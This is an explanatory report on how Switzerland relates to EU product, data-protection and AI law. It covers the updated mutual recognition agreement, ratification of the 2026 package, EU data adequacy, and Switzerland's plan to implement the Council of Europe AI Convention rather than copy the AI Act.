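Medical devices, lifts and the seven other Section A sectors are harder to judge. The EU could argue that the AI requirements belong to the area the MRA covers, because nobody may sell such a product without meeting them. Switzerland could answer that the AI Act is a general law on AI, which the two sides never agreed to include. BAKOM wrote that the two sides "could" decide to extend the MRA to the AI Act's product rules, so it evidently didn't regard the extension as automatic. But it wrote this before the negotiations ended. A tribunal might have to settle the point.

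In practice, Switzerland might not want to resist adopting equivalent AI rules. Swiss makers of these products have to meet the AI requirements in the EU anyway, and equivalent Swiss rules would be the condition for having their products assessed only once. The stronger reason to resist would be that companies selling only in Switzerland would have to meet requirements they can now ignore.

The MRA does not cover the rest of the Act, namely its rules on hiring and credit scoring, police use of AI, chatbots and general-purpose models, and its list of banned practices. Switzerland would have no treaty duty to copy these rules, and they would apply to Swiss companies only through their business in the EU, as they do today.

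### The road to ratification

Switzerland and the EU signed the package on 2 March 2026. The European Parliament must consent before the Council can approve it. A parliamentary committee voted in favour in September, according to Swissinfo's *EU parliament committee backs Swiss-EU treaty package* (2026). Ratification is much less certain in Switzerland.

The Council of States finished its first examination on 1 October, after about 24 hours of debate. *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse des EU-Pakets gut* (Manser, 2026) reports that it approved every part of the package except the electricity agreement, which was not ready. But it made changes that the government had not wanted. Most importantly, it demanded a mandatory referendum, which requires a majority of cantons as well as voters, instead of the optional one that the government had proposed. The chamber backed both a provision for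 the mandatory referendum and a separate constitutional amendment, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026).

On 7 December the National Council voted by 120 to 70, with 5 abstentions, to debate in detail what Swiss politicians call the stabilisation part, which includes the updated MRA and the agreements on free movement, land transport and air transport. Südostschweiz reports that nearly all the opposition came from the Swiss People's Party (SVP), joined by a few Liberals. The vote did not settle the content or the kind of referendum, and the chamber's committees disagree about which kind it should be.

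Supporters of the package make mainly economic arguments. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package*, foreign minister Ignazio Cassis told the Council of States that Switzerland was among the world's 20 largest economies, but that "to retain that strength, we need markets". The majority in the National Council stressed that orderly relations with an important partner are beneficial. The government also says the MRA lowers prices at home, because importers don't have to pay for a second assessment.

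The SVP calls the package a "treaty of subjugation". Opponents of the package say Switzerland would have to adopt foreign law under threat of penalties, with a foreign court interpreting it. As Heimann (2026) sums up the debate in *Bilaterale III*, supporters say the package would save the bilateral path, while opponents say it would end direct democracy.

On product rules alone, the package's supporters have the better case. Switzerland has copied most of these rules for decades without any right to recognition, and the package would give it that right in return for a duty to do roughly what it already does. Parliament and voters could still refuse a new law, though the EU could then take compensatory measures, which a tribunal could review. The opponents' argument is stronger on the free movement of people, where EU rules and Swiss preferences are further apart.

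Voters can't approve the MRA and reject free movement, because both are in the stabilisation part. Much of the debate has been about immigration. The Council of States wants to allow a levy on immigration as a safeguard if numbers cause serious problems, and to stop EU citizens who are unemployed or on social assistance from applying for the new permanent residence status. The government warned that a blanket exclusion of people on social assistance would breach the free movement agreement, Le News reports. If parliament passed the exclusion anyway, the EU could bring a case and, if it won and Switzerland didn't comply, take compensatory measures in the MRA.

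In October, *Bilaterale III* (Schäfer, 2026) reported a calculation that nearly 58% of voters would have to say Yes for a majority of cantons to do the same, because small cantons count as much as Zurich and many of them are more sceptical of the EU. *59-Prozent-Schock für die Euroturbos* (Rafi, 2026) reported that an unpublished analysis by the business federation Economiesuisse put the figure at 59%. These estimates assume that the cantons will differ from one another roughly as they have in the past, so a percentage point either way means little.

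Polls don't suggest that support is that high. Meier's *Bilaterale-III-Befürworter liegen leicht vorne* reports a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 46% were in favour and 40% against. Excluding the undecided, about 53% were in favour, enough to win an optional referendum but short of 58%. To reach 58%, supporters would need to win over about six in seven undecided voters.

There are precedents both for and against requiring a majority of cantons. Volksstimme's *Ständemehr verletzt geltendes Recht*, an opinion article, argues that the requirement would break current law, since neither of the two earlier packages of agreements needed such a majority. Voters approved those packages with 67.2% and 54.6%, and the second result would fall short of the threshold estimated for this package. Supporters of the requirement can cite the 1992 EEA vote, which needed a majority of both voters and cantons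 and concerned a treaty that also involved adopting new EU law.

The Council of States voted 23 to 17 to require a cantonal majority. Parliament will decide in December or March, according to Schäfer. Either way, the new Machinery Regulation will apply before the Swiss vote.

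## How has Switzerland kept its data protection recognition?

In January 2024, the European Commission confirmed its adequacy decision for Switzerland, so personal data could keep flowing there freely. Swiss makers of medical devices had by then been without EU recognition for more than two and a half years. Swiss data protection law differs from EU law much more than Swiss device law does, so similar rules can't explain why Switzerland kept its recognition for data protection but lost it for medical devices.

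### How adequacy works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. If a company in Lyon wants to send customer records to India, it normally has to agree on standard contract clauses with the recipient and check whether Indian authorities could access the data. Switzerland's adequacy decision removes these steps, so the company can send the same records to Zurich as easily as to Munich.

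The GDPR applies directly to foreign companies, including Swiss ones, that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, even though the EU recognises Swiss data protection as adequate. By 2019, proceedings by EU authorities had already affected some Swiss companies, according to *Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC) insists on the need to* (2019), the law firm Walder Wyss' summary of the annual report of the FDPIC, the Swiss data protection regulator.

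The standard for adequacy comes from a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian activist, had complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The court held that a third country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country's law can differ from EU law but has to work in practice, and the Commission must also examine how far police and intelligence services can access the data. The Commission had not done this properly for the United States, so the court struck down its adequacy decision. In 2020, after another complaint by Schrems, the court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. Both rulings took effect immediately, and thousands of American companies lost the arrangement under which they had received European data.

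The Commission decides whether a country meets the standard. It first consults the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and it needs the approval of a committee of member states. It must then keep monitoring the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection gets worse, the Commission can suspend, amend or withdraw the decision. The country has no vote, and datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, notes that countries are not entitled to an adequacy decision.

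### From 2000 to 2024

The Commission recognised Switzerland on 26 July 2000, the same day it adopted the American decision that the court struck down in 2015. Neither decision dealt adequately with government access to data. According to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB letter to the European Commission on its review* (2024), the Commission had not examined such access in Switzerland or in ten other countries and territories that it recognised under the old rules.

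When the GDPR replaced those rules in 2018, the old decisions remained in force, but the Commission would now judge the eleven against a stricter law. It began its review in spring 2019, according to Walder Wyss' *European Commission confirms the adequacy of Swiss data protection law* (2024). The Swiss government had already sent parliament a bill in September 2017 to replace the country's 1992 data protection act. According to the Federal Office of Justice's *Adequacy of Switzerland by the EU*, the act was revised because of new technology and the reforms in the EU and the Council of Europe.

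Parliament split the bill in two. It passed the rules on police and criminal justice in September 2018, because the Schengen agreement required them. The rest had no treaty deadline, and parliament did not pass it until 25 September 2020. Meanwhile, the FDPIC pressed for protection in line with that of Switzerland's neighbours, since the Commission planned to report in May 2020. The new act came into force on 1 September 2023, almost six years after the government had proposed it.

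The Commission's report was also late, which helped Switzerland. If the Commission had reported on time, it would have had to judge an act from 1992 and a bill that parliament had not finished. According to datenrecht.ch, one reason for the delay was that the Commission paused its work to take account of the 2020 ruling.

The Commission published its report on 15 January 2024, four and a half months after the new Swiss act took effect, and confirmed all eleven decisions. It wrote that the act had "further increased the convergence with the EU's data protection framework", especially on sensitive data and international transfers. It also welcomed Switzerland's September 2023 ratification of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty. It found that "clear, precise and accessible rules" governed Swiss authorities' access to data, and that people could seek redress.

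The Commission set no conditions or deadlines in its conclusions on Switzerland. Its only warning, addressed to all eleven countries and territories it reviewed, was that it would monitor their law and "actual practice" and use its powers if protection declined.

The European Data Protection Board was less satisfied with the review. The Commission did not have to consult it formally, because no decision changed, but in December 2024 the Board wrote to ask for more detail next time. It said the country reports had covered several subjects unevenly, including the legal grounds for using data, limits on people's rights and safeguards for automated decisions. The report on Switzerland covered all of these, while the one on Israel covered none. This suggests that the Commission was not looking for reasons to withdraw a decision, although Israeli law may still have such rules.

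The Board also named points to watch on government access to data in all eleven. Police and intelligence services should not have blanket exemptions from data protection rules. Supervisors need powers to correct abuses as well as investigate them, and companies that voluntarily hand data to the authorities should keep records of these disclosures.

### How much difference the EU accepts

Switzerland's revised data protection act resembles the GDPR in its basic principles and many of its rights, but differs on several points that companies care about.

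| | GDPR | Swiss act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | CHF 250,000 |
| Who pays | Usually the organisation, for intentional or negligent breaches | Usually an individual, for wilful breaches only |
| Legal basis | Always necessary | Companies need one only if they breach the act's principles |
| Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Prohibited, with exceptions | Permitted, but the person can usually demand human review |
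| Regulator | Can stop data processing and usually impose fines | Can stop data processing but not impose fines |

The gap is widest for fines. Under the GDPR, a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined €40 million for a serious breach. In Switzerland, a manager could be fined at most CHF 250,000, and only if a cantonal prosecutor can show intent. According to the FDPIC's *Criminal law* page, prosecutors can fine the company instead only if the fine would be no more than CHF 50,000 and finding the person responsible would take too much effort.

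Many breaches carry no fine. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Data Protection* (2020) makes it an offence, for example, to wilfully withhold required information from people about the use of their data, or to send data abroad without safeguards. But a shop that collects far more data than it needs commits no offence. The FDPIC can order the shop to stop, and a fine is possible only if somebody wilfully disobeys an order that threatens one.

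The two laws also have opposite default rules for how companies use personal data. The GDPR prohibits such use unless the company has one of six legal bases, such as consent or a contract. Swiss law generally permits it as long as the company respects principles such as proportionality and good faith, as Bär & Karrer's *Data Protection & Cybersecurity In Switzerland 2026* (2026) explains. A company that breaches a principle needs a justification, such as an overriding interest. Federal bodies always need some legal authority to use personal data, as in the EU.

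Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application without anybody looking at it. In the EU, the bank may rely on such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. A Swiss bank doesn't need any of these, but it must tell the applicant that the decision was automated and, on request, let them give their view and have a person review it. The applicant can also ask about the logic behind the decision.

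The regulator's powers have moved closer to those of EU regulators. Under the old act, the FDPIC could only make recommendations to companies and go to court if a company ignored them. In its guide to the revised act, the FDPIC (2022) listed binding rulings and a duty to investigate violations as new. It can now order a company to change or stop its data processing and delete the data. Parliament elects the head of the FDPIC, and the government must pass the regulator's budget request to Parliament unchanged, which protects its independence.

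Swiss law is stricter in a few places. Its definition of sensitive data is slightly broader and includes data on social assistance, and companies must tell people which countries will receive their data. But these additions hardly make up for the difference in fines. The Commission evidently accepted that difference because it was judging the whole system, including the courts and the limits on surveillance. Switzerland has much less room for its own rules under the MRA.

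### The British case

The United Kingdom kept its recognition even after loosening its data protection law. When it left the EU, it retained the GDPR almost unchanged, and in June 2021 the Commission adopted two decisions, one for general data and one for police data. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn (2025) notes that these decisions were unusual because they were set to lapse after four years unless the Commission acted.

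As the deadline approached, the British parliament was finishing the Data (Use and Access) Act, which allows fully automated decisions in more situations as long as people can still obtain human review. The European Commission (2025) extended its decisions by six months to examine the new law. The European Data Protection Board gave its opinion on 16 October 2025, according to eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, and the member states approved the renewal.

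The Commission concluded that British protection was still essentially equivalent, as Hunton's *European Commission Renews UK Data Adequacy Decisions* reports. The new decisions expire on 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) called the renewal "an expected outcome".

The British renewal suggests that a country can relax some rules, including rules that matter for AI, without losing adequacy. But the British decision, unlike the Swiss one, had an expiry date, so the British government had to wait for the Commission's verdict while companies prepared for a possible lapse.

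As a Schengen state, Switzerland is part of the EU's system for police data. The EU's adequacy decision for Switzerland doesn't cover law enforcement transfers, which come under the Schengen rules. Schengen membership also means Switzerland is bound by the Commission's decision on British police data.

### Swiss data law and AI

Switzerland has no AI Act, but its data protection act already applies whenever an AI system uses personal data. That includes training a model, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. A company planning a high-risk use, such as analysing health data on a large scale, must assess the risks beforehand.

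The FDPIC has already examined how the platform X used personal data to train its chatbot Grok, and accepted the practice after X let users opt out. It also cleared the AI cameras at the self-service checkouts of Coop, a supermarket chain, because they couldn't recognise faces. But in May 2025 it ordered PostFinance, a bank that identified customers by their voices, to delete the voiceprints of everyone who hadn't explicitly consented. PostFinance appealed.

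These cases also show the limits of data protection law. The FDPIC could examine how the Coop cameras used shoppers' data, but nobody had to prove beforehand that the cameras were accurate. The act does not cover AI that uses no personal data, such as a system that controls lift doors.

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so the Commission can't declare Swiss AI law good enough for Swiss providers to follow instead. Even a decision modelled on data adequacy would be of limited help, because data adequacy makes transfers easier without exempting anyone from EU law. If a hospital in Munich may lawfully share its patients' scans with the company in Bern whose software reads lung scans, adequacy lets the hospital send them without extra safeguards. But to sell the finished software in Munich, the company still has to go through the EU's conformity assessment.

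In its 2024 analysis, the Bundesamt für Justiz (Federal Office of Justice) was very cautious about whether weak Swiss AI rules could endanger adequacy. It said only that the level of protection in Swiss law "could" be relevant, because using AI in the EU can involve sending personal data to Switzerland and processing it there.

A country doesn't need an AI law for the EU to recognise its data protection as adequate, so the lack of a conformity assessment for hiring software would probably not matter. But the parts of AI regulation that also protect personal data could. The European Data Protection Board called safeguards for automated decisions particularly important because of the rapid development of AI, and asked the Commission to describe them in more detail in future reviews. If Switzerland abolished a rejected applicant's right to have a person review the decision, the Commission's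 next adequacy review, due around 2028, could become difficult. The renewal of Britain's adequacy status suggests that the Commission would tolerate smaller changes.

Surveillance is probably a bigger risk to Switzerland's recognition than weak AI rules, because government access to data was central to both rulings against the United States. Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted email, decided not to host its AI servers in Switzerland because of proposed changes to surveillance law, according to Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025). The dispute over these changes was still going on in September 2026 (Zhang, *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*, 2026). The government has also sent parliament a revision of the Intelligence Service Act, which would change how the service gathers and processes data but also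 strengthen independent oversight. The Commission would count the stronger oversight in Switzerland's favour.

### If the EU loosens the GDPR

Switzerland spent years catching up with the GDPR, which the Commission now wants to relax. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed letting companies train AI on personal data without explicit consent in many cases. It also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data to exclude data from which a company can't identify anyone. The package's changes to the AI Act are now law, but the GDPR changes were in a separate proposal.

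*EU backslides on AI rules* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports sharply divided reactions to the plan. Schrems called it "the biggest attack on the digital rights of European citizens" in recent years. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at EPFL in Lausanne, welcomed it and described the GDPR as "overly burdensome".

If the EU adopted these changes and Switzerland did nothing, Swiss law would become stricter than EU law on some points. This would not endanger adequacy, which only sets a minimum. It could inconvenience Swiss companies, which might have to treat certain data as personal at home but not in the EU. The change might be small for AI training, since the FDPIC already accepted an opt-out instead of consent in the Grok case.

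Switzerland could also loosen its own law, but if it did so before the EU, it would risk falling below the current standard. If it waited and copied the EU's changes, the risk would be much lower, though not zero, because the Court of Justice could find that the loosened GDPR itself violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court interprets "essentially equivalent" in light of that Charter. The safest course for adequacy is therefore to wait, and Ibrahim expects the EU's retreat to give the Swiss government a convenient pretext for waiting.

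### Data that goes on to the United States

The Commission also looks at Swiss rules on transferring personal data to other countries, because data that arrives in Zurich from the EU may end up on an American company's servers. Without such rules, a company in Lyon could get round the EU's restrictions by sending its records through Switzerland.

Until 2020, Switzerland had its own version of the EU-US Privacy Shield. Two months after the EU court struck down the EU version, the Swiss data protection regulator (FDPIC) concluded that the Swiss one did not provide adequate protection either. Byte Back's *Switzerland's DPA Concludes that Swiss-US Privacy Shield Does Not Provide Adequate Level* (2020) reports that the regulator acknowledged the EU ruling didn't bind Switzerland but felt "compelled" to reassess the American system. Switzerland thus adapted to an EU judgment much as it adapts to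 EU legislation.

The next arrangement also depended on Washington. In October 2022 the US government created a complaints procedure for foreigners who believe that American intelligence services have misused their data. Only people from "qualifying states" can use it, and the Attorney General decides which states qualify, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Designation of Switzerland as a Qualifying State*. The EU recognised the new system in July 2023. The Swiss government followed only after the Federal Office of Justice's *Assessment of adequacy* (2024) had examined American law, and the Swiss framework took effect on 15 September 2024. It covers only certified American companies, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

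Under the revised act, the Swiss government decides for itself which countries it considers adequate, as the FDPIC notes on its website. During tariff talks with the United States, it promised to ease data transfers there. If it removed the need for certification, for example, the Commission could object that European data was no longer safe in Switzerland. The European Data Protection Board has already stressed that onward transfers must not undermine the protection of people in the EU.

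### Why data fared better than devices

| | Personal data | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, with the member states' approval | The Swiss-EU Joint Committee, where either side can block an update |
| What has to match | The overall level of protection, including limits on state access | The product rules |
| When EU law changed | The old decision remained valid | Recognition ended |
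| Link to the framework agreement | None in the Commission's published reasons | The Commission stated it openly |

One explanation for the different outcomes is their legal form. Adequacy is a decision by the EU alone, based on legal criteria, while the MRA is a treaty that the two sides have to renegotiate piece by piece. Yet the treaty should have given Switzerland more influence, since Swiss officials sit on the Joint Committee and have no vote on adequacy. (The Swiss data protection act even allows the government to conclude treaties on mutual adequacy, but the experience with devices suggests that a treaty wouldn't necessarily be safer.)

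The EU decides alone, on legal criteria, whether to recognise another country's data protection, but it can still use such decisions as political leverage. It did so with Swiss stock exchanges, whose recognition also rested on legal criteria. In December 2017 the Commission recognised the exchanges for just one year and linked an extension to progress on the framework agreement. It extended recognition once, by six months, and then let it lapse at the end of June 2019.

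The legal form of recognition matters mainly because it determines what happens if the Commission does nothing. Recognition of stock exchanges had an expiry date, and recognition of devices depended on updating a chapter after the law changed, so the Commission could end either by not acting. The GDPR, by contrast, kept existing adequacy decisions in force until the Commission changed them. To put pressure on Switzerland, the Commission would have had to withdraw a valid decision and justify doing so on data protection grounds.

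The British decisions are harder to explain this way. The Commission adopted them in 2021, during a dispute with the UK over trade rules for Northern Ireland. They had an expiry date, which the Commission could have used as leverage, but it renewed them. The Commission may be more reluctant to bargain with data than with products or stock exchanges.

The EU has reasons not to withdraw Switzerland's adequacy decision over unrelated disputes. European companies would also suffer if transfers to Switzerland suddenly required extra safeguards, and the harm would spread across industries because nearly every company with Swiss customers or staff sends personal data there. According to datenrecht.ch, the EU also treats adequacy as a strategic instrument, partly because several other countries respect or adopt its decisions. Those countries would have less reason to do so if the EU started withdrawing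 decisions for reasons unrelated to data protection.

Better relations may have helped as well, since talks on the new Swiss-EU package began two months after the Commission's report. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the Swiss decision also survived the breakdown of talks in 2021, and the Commission confirmed ten other decisions on the same day as Switzerland's. The long wait for the report is not a sign of pressure on Switzerland, because New Zealand and Uruguay waited just as long.

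The Court of Justice could strike down the Swiss data adequacy decision even if the EU and Switzerland both wanted to keep it, a risk that device recognition doesn't carry. Anyone whose data goes from the EU to Switzerland could complain to a national regulator, as Schrems did, and the case could reach the court.

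## What has Switzerland decided to do about AI?

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention rather than introduce a general AI law modelled on the EU's AI Act. The convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU and to which Switzerland belongs. Parliament would change Swiss law where the treaty requires it, as far as possible by amending the laws of individual sectors. Nearly two years later, the government has yet to publish a draft of these changes.

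### From no new law to a review

At first the government thought it needed no AI legislation. A working group of federal offices concluded in 2019 that existing law was sufficient in principle, although some uses of AI needed clarification. In 2020 the government gave the federal administration seven guidelines for its own use of AI. When BAKOM, the federal communications office, surveyed other offices in 2024, just over a third of those that answered wanted the guidelines changed, mainly to make them more concrete.

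On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a full review. By then companies and authorities were using AI in many more fields, as the Bundesamt für Justiz (Federal Office of Justice) noted, and both the EU and the Council of Europe were writing rules. Officials had to start from existing Swiss law, pay particular attention to fundamental rights, and look for approaches compatible with both the AI Act and the AI Convention. The result, BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), put these options to the government:

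| Option | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Continue by sector | Each federal office changes the laws in its own field; Switzerland doesn't ratify the Convention |
| Ratify the Convention, minimal version | Duties mainly for the state, lighter ones for companies |
| Ratify the Convention, ambitious version | Similar duties for the state and companies |
| Ratify the Convention and follow the AI Act | A product law for AI with risk categories and duties for providers and deployers |

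All the options include the sector-by-sector work in the first option. The Federal Council chose to ratify the Convention but didn't say how much it would require of companies. It wanted general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025), which announced the decision, names healthcare and transport as sectors where separate work would continue.

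The government's preference for sector laws goes somewhat against what its own offices had said. BAKOM asked 66 of them and received 41 answers. Most that answered thought rules for individual sectors would not be enough, because problems such as unexplained decisions arise across sectors. They also feared that separate laws would contradict each other and take different amounts of time.

### What the AI Convention requires

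The Council of Europe adopted the Convention in May 2024, after 57 countries negotiated it under a Swiss chair. The United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, on behalf of its 27 members, signed it that September. Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences.

States that ratify the Convention must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to last use. The treaty's principles include transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection and reliability. States must also assess the risks of AI systems, have authorities that check compliance, and give people effective ways to challenge violations of their rights. They report their progress to a conference of the parties, but the Convention has no court of its own.

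The AI Act mostly regulates AI as a product, while the Convention deals with its effects on people's rights. The Convention doesn't require a conformity assessment, a CE mark or a representative, and it doesn't list high-risk uses or ban any use. The law firm Homburger points out that a state only has to assess whether specific rules are necessary. The AI Act bans social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment), but Switzerland could ratify the Convention and decide it doesn't need such a ban. The Convention also excludes defence and most research, and lets states choose whether to apply it to national security.

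The Convention leaves states the most freedom over private companies. It applies directly when a federal office uses software to decide who receives a benefit. If an insurer uses similar software to set premiums, the state must address the risks in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, but it can choose how. The state must explain its approach to private companies in a formal declaration.

BAKOM concluded that the Convention would apply to companies only where fundamental rights apply between private parties. These rights mainly protect people from the state. Some also bind private parties directly, such as the constitutional right of women and men to equal pay, and others do so through ordinary laws. On this reading, companies would have few obligations under the Convention where Swiss law has not extended fundamental rights to private dealings, and people often have the least protection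 in those cases. But BAKOM thought that voluntary commitments by companies would probably not satisfy the Convention unless the state also took measures.

### The gaps in Swiss law

The Federal Office of Justice compared Swiss law with the Convention and found that it already met the requirements in some areas, such as the protection of democratic processes. The main gaps were in transparency, impact assessment and supervision.

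Companies must tell people when software makes an important decision about them, but only if the software decides alone. If a bank clerk approves the software's recommendation to refuse a loan, the applicant may never learn that AI was involved. Authorities also have no general duty to list their AI systems in a public register. Better transparency would make other laws more effective, because people can hardly prove that software discriminated against them if they don't know it was used.

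Swiss law requires impact assessments only in certain fields. The best-known requirement is in data protection law and applies when the use of personal data creates a high risk. For example, customs officers might use software that selects trains for checks based on general statistics about routes. This could lead them to stop certain groups of people more often, but if the software uses no personal data, nobody has to assess that risk beforehand.

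In a similar debate in the EU, Germany's federal government argued in October 2025 that the AI Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights should be removed because the assessment under data protection law was sufficient. Swiss opponents of a new duty could make the same argument, though it would not apply to systems like the one for trains.

Switzerland divides supervision among authorities with their own fields, such as FINMA for finance and the FDPIC for data protection. None of them is responsible for checking whether AI in general respects the rights in the Convention, so Parliament would have to create a legal basis for such checks.

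Outside these areas, the review found fewer problems. Swiss liability and criminal law are worded broadly enough to cover most harm involving AI. But lawyers disagree about whether copyright law requires permission to train a model on protected works.

How well a new law fills the gaps depends on whether the government chooses the minimal or the ambitious version. BAKOM sketched both:

| | Minimal version | Ambitious version |
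|---|---|---|
| Public register | AI systems used by the state | Possibly companies' systems too |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and a few companies | More companies, in more detail, possibly with official approval |
| Discrimination | No extension of existing guarantees | Possibly more protection from discrimination by private parties |
| New powers for supervisors | Investigating | Possibly also binding decisions and penalties |
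| Coordination | An existing office or network | Possibly a new office |

Even the minimal version could help the loan applicant, because the duty to inform people might also cover decisions that software makes only in part. However, if supervisors could investigate but not give orders, a company that ignored the new duties might face few consequences.

### Why Switzerland did not follow the AI Act

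A central objection to a Swiss version of the AI Act was the amount of new regulation. Such a law would have imposed duties on companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and BAKOM expected Switzerland to end up with nearly as many AI rules as an EU member. BAKOM cited EU estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to 4 to 5% of investment in high-risk systems, plus 2 to 5% for conformity assessments.

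Copying the law also would not have improved access to the EU market unless the MRA was extended. BAKOM thought this was impossible before the Swiss-EU package took effect, which would be in 2028 at the earliest.

Imports were another concern. If Switzerland adopted the EU's requirements, an American or Korean company would have to meet them to sell its AI products there. Today it can ignore them if it sells in Switzerland but not in the EU, so Swiss customers have a wider choice.

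Finally, the AI Act was so new that even EU members didn't know how parts of it would work. Many of the companies BAKOM consulted wanted to see how member states applied it before Switzerland decided.

Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU have to comply with the EU's AI Act anyway, so the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) expected them to have no additional costs under a Swiss version. The burden would have fallen on companies that make or use AI only in Switzerland. Nobody knows how many products this would affect, or even how large the Swiss AI market is. BAKOM sent companies a questionnaire about the effects of the AI Act but received very few answers. The government therefore had little evidence on whether the benefits of a Swiss AI Act would exceed the costs.

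Events since 2025 have strengthened the argument for waiting. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, moved the AI requirements for machinery into another law and withdrawn a planned directive on liability for AI. If Switzerland had copied the AI Act in 2025, it would already have had to revise its copy. But this argument will weaken as the EU's rules start to apply and its technical standards are published.

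The decision partly departs from Switzerland's habit of copying EU product law. A Swiss act on technical barriers to trade requires officials to align product rules with those of the country's main trading partners. Officials could therefore add the EU's AI requirements to the rules for lifts, toys or medical devices one by one, without a general AI law. For machinery, the updated MRA would probably oblige them to adopt equivalent requirements.

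### Where the work stands

The government had planned to publish a draft law by the end of 2026, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. On 28 October 2026 it announced that the consultation on the draft would take place in spring 2027. In a Swiss consultation, anyone, including cantons, parties and associations, can comment on a draft before the government sends a bill to parliament.

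*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by OFCOM (BAKOM), lists the draft's subjects as transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Both the minimal and the ambitious version would cover these, so the list doesn't show which one the government prefers. According to *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, by the law firm Wenger Vieli, the chosen approach leaves room for rules similar to the EU's risk categories, and even for bans.

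After the consultation, both chambers of parliament must approve the bill and the ratification. The ratification is then subject to an optional referendum. The revision of the data protection act took almost six years. The AI law may take less time, but it will probably not apply before December 2027, when the EU's rules for hiring software start to apply.

In the meantime, the government is promoting voluntary measures. At a meeting of its digital advisory board in February 2026, representatives of the media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants from politics, business, academia and civil society broadly supported combining a law with voluntary measures, since the voluntary measures can start much sooner.

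In October 2026 OFCOM published a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It contains sample text at three levels of detail and suggests how to organise the drafting. An industry association could start with a short statement of principles and add detailed rules later. The Swiss Press Council has already added guidance on AI to its code for journalists.

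Voluntary codes can show companies what good practice looks like, but no company has to adopt one, and careless companies are the least likely to. This is a serious weakness if the codes are meant to help implement a human rights treaty.

### Rules for individual sectors

OFCOM also published a report on what federal offices are doing about AI in their own fields, including transport, energy, health and media. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the report is meant to show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks. It follows a 2024 survey, which indicates how varied the work is.

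One of the most concrete projects was in transport, where an ordinance on automated driving came into force in March 2025. It sets out what drivers and operators must do when a vehicle drives itself, which makes it easier for courts to decide, after an accident, who was careless. In finance, FINMA was already checking how banks and insurers handled the risks of AI, while another office examined whether the law needed changes. The energy office was still studying standards and practice abroad.

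When the federal police were buying a new fingerprint identification system, they wrote rules on the responsible use of AI into the contract with the supplier, because such systems commonly use AI. The police unit that uses the system also needs accreditation, which requires it to validate its methods and make its results traceable. The contract gives people some of the protection an AI law would, but only from this one system.

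AI is entering other legislation through two bills. The first would regulate large online platforms such as Google, Facebook and TikTok. After the consultation, the Federal Council added AI platforms to the bill and strengthened the protection of minors, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023, since updated). In October 2026, *Plattformregulierung*, a comment in the business magazine Bilanz, called for stricter rules than the government had proposed.

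The second bill would make large technology companies pay for the journalism they use. The government had left AI out of it, but both chambers of parliament sent it back. Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025) reports that the government now has to examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payments to the media.

Regulating AI by sector lets experts write rules that fit a particular use, but progress is uneven. In 2024 Switzerland was close to having detailed rules for self-driving cars, but it had no dedicated sector office to propose rules for hiring software.

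### Zurich and Munich compared

The differences between Swiss and EU rules are easiest to see by looking at the people affected. The table compares pairs of people, one in Zurich and one in Munich, who encounter the same AI system.

| | Zurich now | Zurich under the planned law | Munich now | Munich once the AI Act fully applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Can demand human review of fully automated decisions | May also learn when AI only helped to decide | Limits on fully automated decisions; broad ban on discrimination in hiring | Duties for software makers and employers; applicants must be told |
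| Patient | Device must pass a safety assessment | Depends partly on the canton | Same as in Zurich | Assessment also covers the AI; duties for the hospital |
| User of a general-purpose model | Data protection law | Possibly new transparency rules | Duties for model providers; chatbots must identify themselves | Duties cover older models too |

Suppose an employer's software scores every applicant and a recruiter makes the final decision after a quick look at the scores. In Zurich, the duty to inform people about automated decisions doesn't apply, because a person made the decision. It might apply in Munich, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it, and similar reasoning could apply to job applicants.

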